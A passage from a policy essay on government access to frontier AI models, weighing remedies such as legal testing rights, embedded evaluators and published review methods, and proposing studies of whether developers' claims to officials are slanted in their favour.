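AISI's most obvious problem is that a company can refuse it access just because refusing is easier. Parliament could solve this by giving AISI a legal right to test any model that a developer wants to sell in Britain. But the US government could still forbid the export of a model, and the developer would then have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The right would also not cover models that a company used only internally, such as the unreleased ones that found the weaknesses in cryptography.

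Embedded evaluators could see those models. Someone who works inside a company for three months can read internal test results, talk to the people who ran the tests and notice which tests are missing. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can produce information officials wouldn't otherwise get. But Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, and a company with more to hide could decline. Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they sit beside every day. Rotating them between companies would help, as would a rule that lets the company correct factual errors and remove dangerous details from their reports but not change the conclusions.

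Public funding would reduce the need for testers paid by developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of AISI and the covert tests by Congress's investigators, but the concern about outside testers is fair, because an evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again has a reason to judge the model leniently.

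More money for CAISI seems worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other remedies. At $10 million a year, CAISI costs very little by the standards of the industry it examines. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, possibly because the company would rather deal with one federal body than with fifty states, but that isn't a reason to withhold the money. However, AISI already had about eight times CAISI's budget when it lost access, so more money is no substitute for legal powers.

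Published methods would help officials and researchers who will never get access. De Mooy points to the export controls on encryption, under which the American government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its methods of assessment classified. The government could do the same for AI by publishing which abilities lead to a review, how long the review can last and what outcomes are possible. This would not help an attacker, and neither would her other proposals: written reasons and a right of appeal for developers, and yearly public figures on how many models the government has reviewed.

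AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Sharing the software makes it much easier for one country to repeat another's test. But a flaw in it could affect all their results in the same way, so agreement between institutes is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

These remedies concern what developers share with governments, but governments don't always pass on what they learn. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked in July to meet AISI, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI then suggested a date during a recess, when members would be away. This may have been just bad administration. But Parliament would have to pass any law on access, and its members will find it hard to judge what AISI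 needs if they can't meet with it.

A right to access models, with public money to use it, would probably help AISI most. Published methods would be more useful to legislators and small regulators, who are unlikely ever to test a model themselves.

### Checking whether developers' claims mislead

Researchers could collect every factual claim that developers made to officials in one year, such as a model's success rate or the number of serious flaws found, and compare each claim with what independent testers later established. If the errors came from ordinary uncertainty, about half should favour the developer. If 16 claims were wrong and 14 of those errors favoured the developer, that would be strong evidence of distortion, because the probability of at least 14 doing so by chance is about 0.2%.

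It is hard to decide in advance which kind of claim would benefit a developer, which might want its model to look powerful before a share sale but harmless after an accident. Researchers would therefore have to record what the company stood to gain when it made each claim, before they knew whether the claim was right. They would need private briefings as well as public statements, since a company may be more or less candid with a security agency than with the press.

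The autumn dispute allows a smaller comparison. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If British officials used AISI's terms to describe Astra, including the test conditions, but used Anthropic's terms for Mythos 5.1, their view of a model depended on who had told them about it. They may have learned to treat developers' claims with caution if they described both models with equal care. Two models would support only a tentative answer, but the letters and briefings needed for the comparison should still exist.

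An experiment could measure the effect of the source more cleanly. Researchers would give officials the same test result and tell each one, at random, that it came from the developer, that it came from AISI, or that AISI had confirmed the developer's claim. Officials would be trusting developers too much if their estimates changed equally in all three groups. Ignoring the developer's version completely would also be a mistake, because they might miss a true warning.

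The companies could also help settle the cryptography case. Once most organisations have moved to the newer standards, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their methods and the dates of their discoveries without putting anyone at risk. Independent cryptographers could then judge whether the threat in December 2026 was as limited as the companies told the US government.
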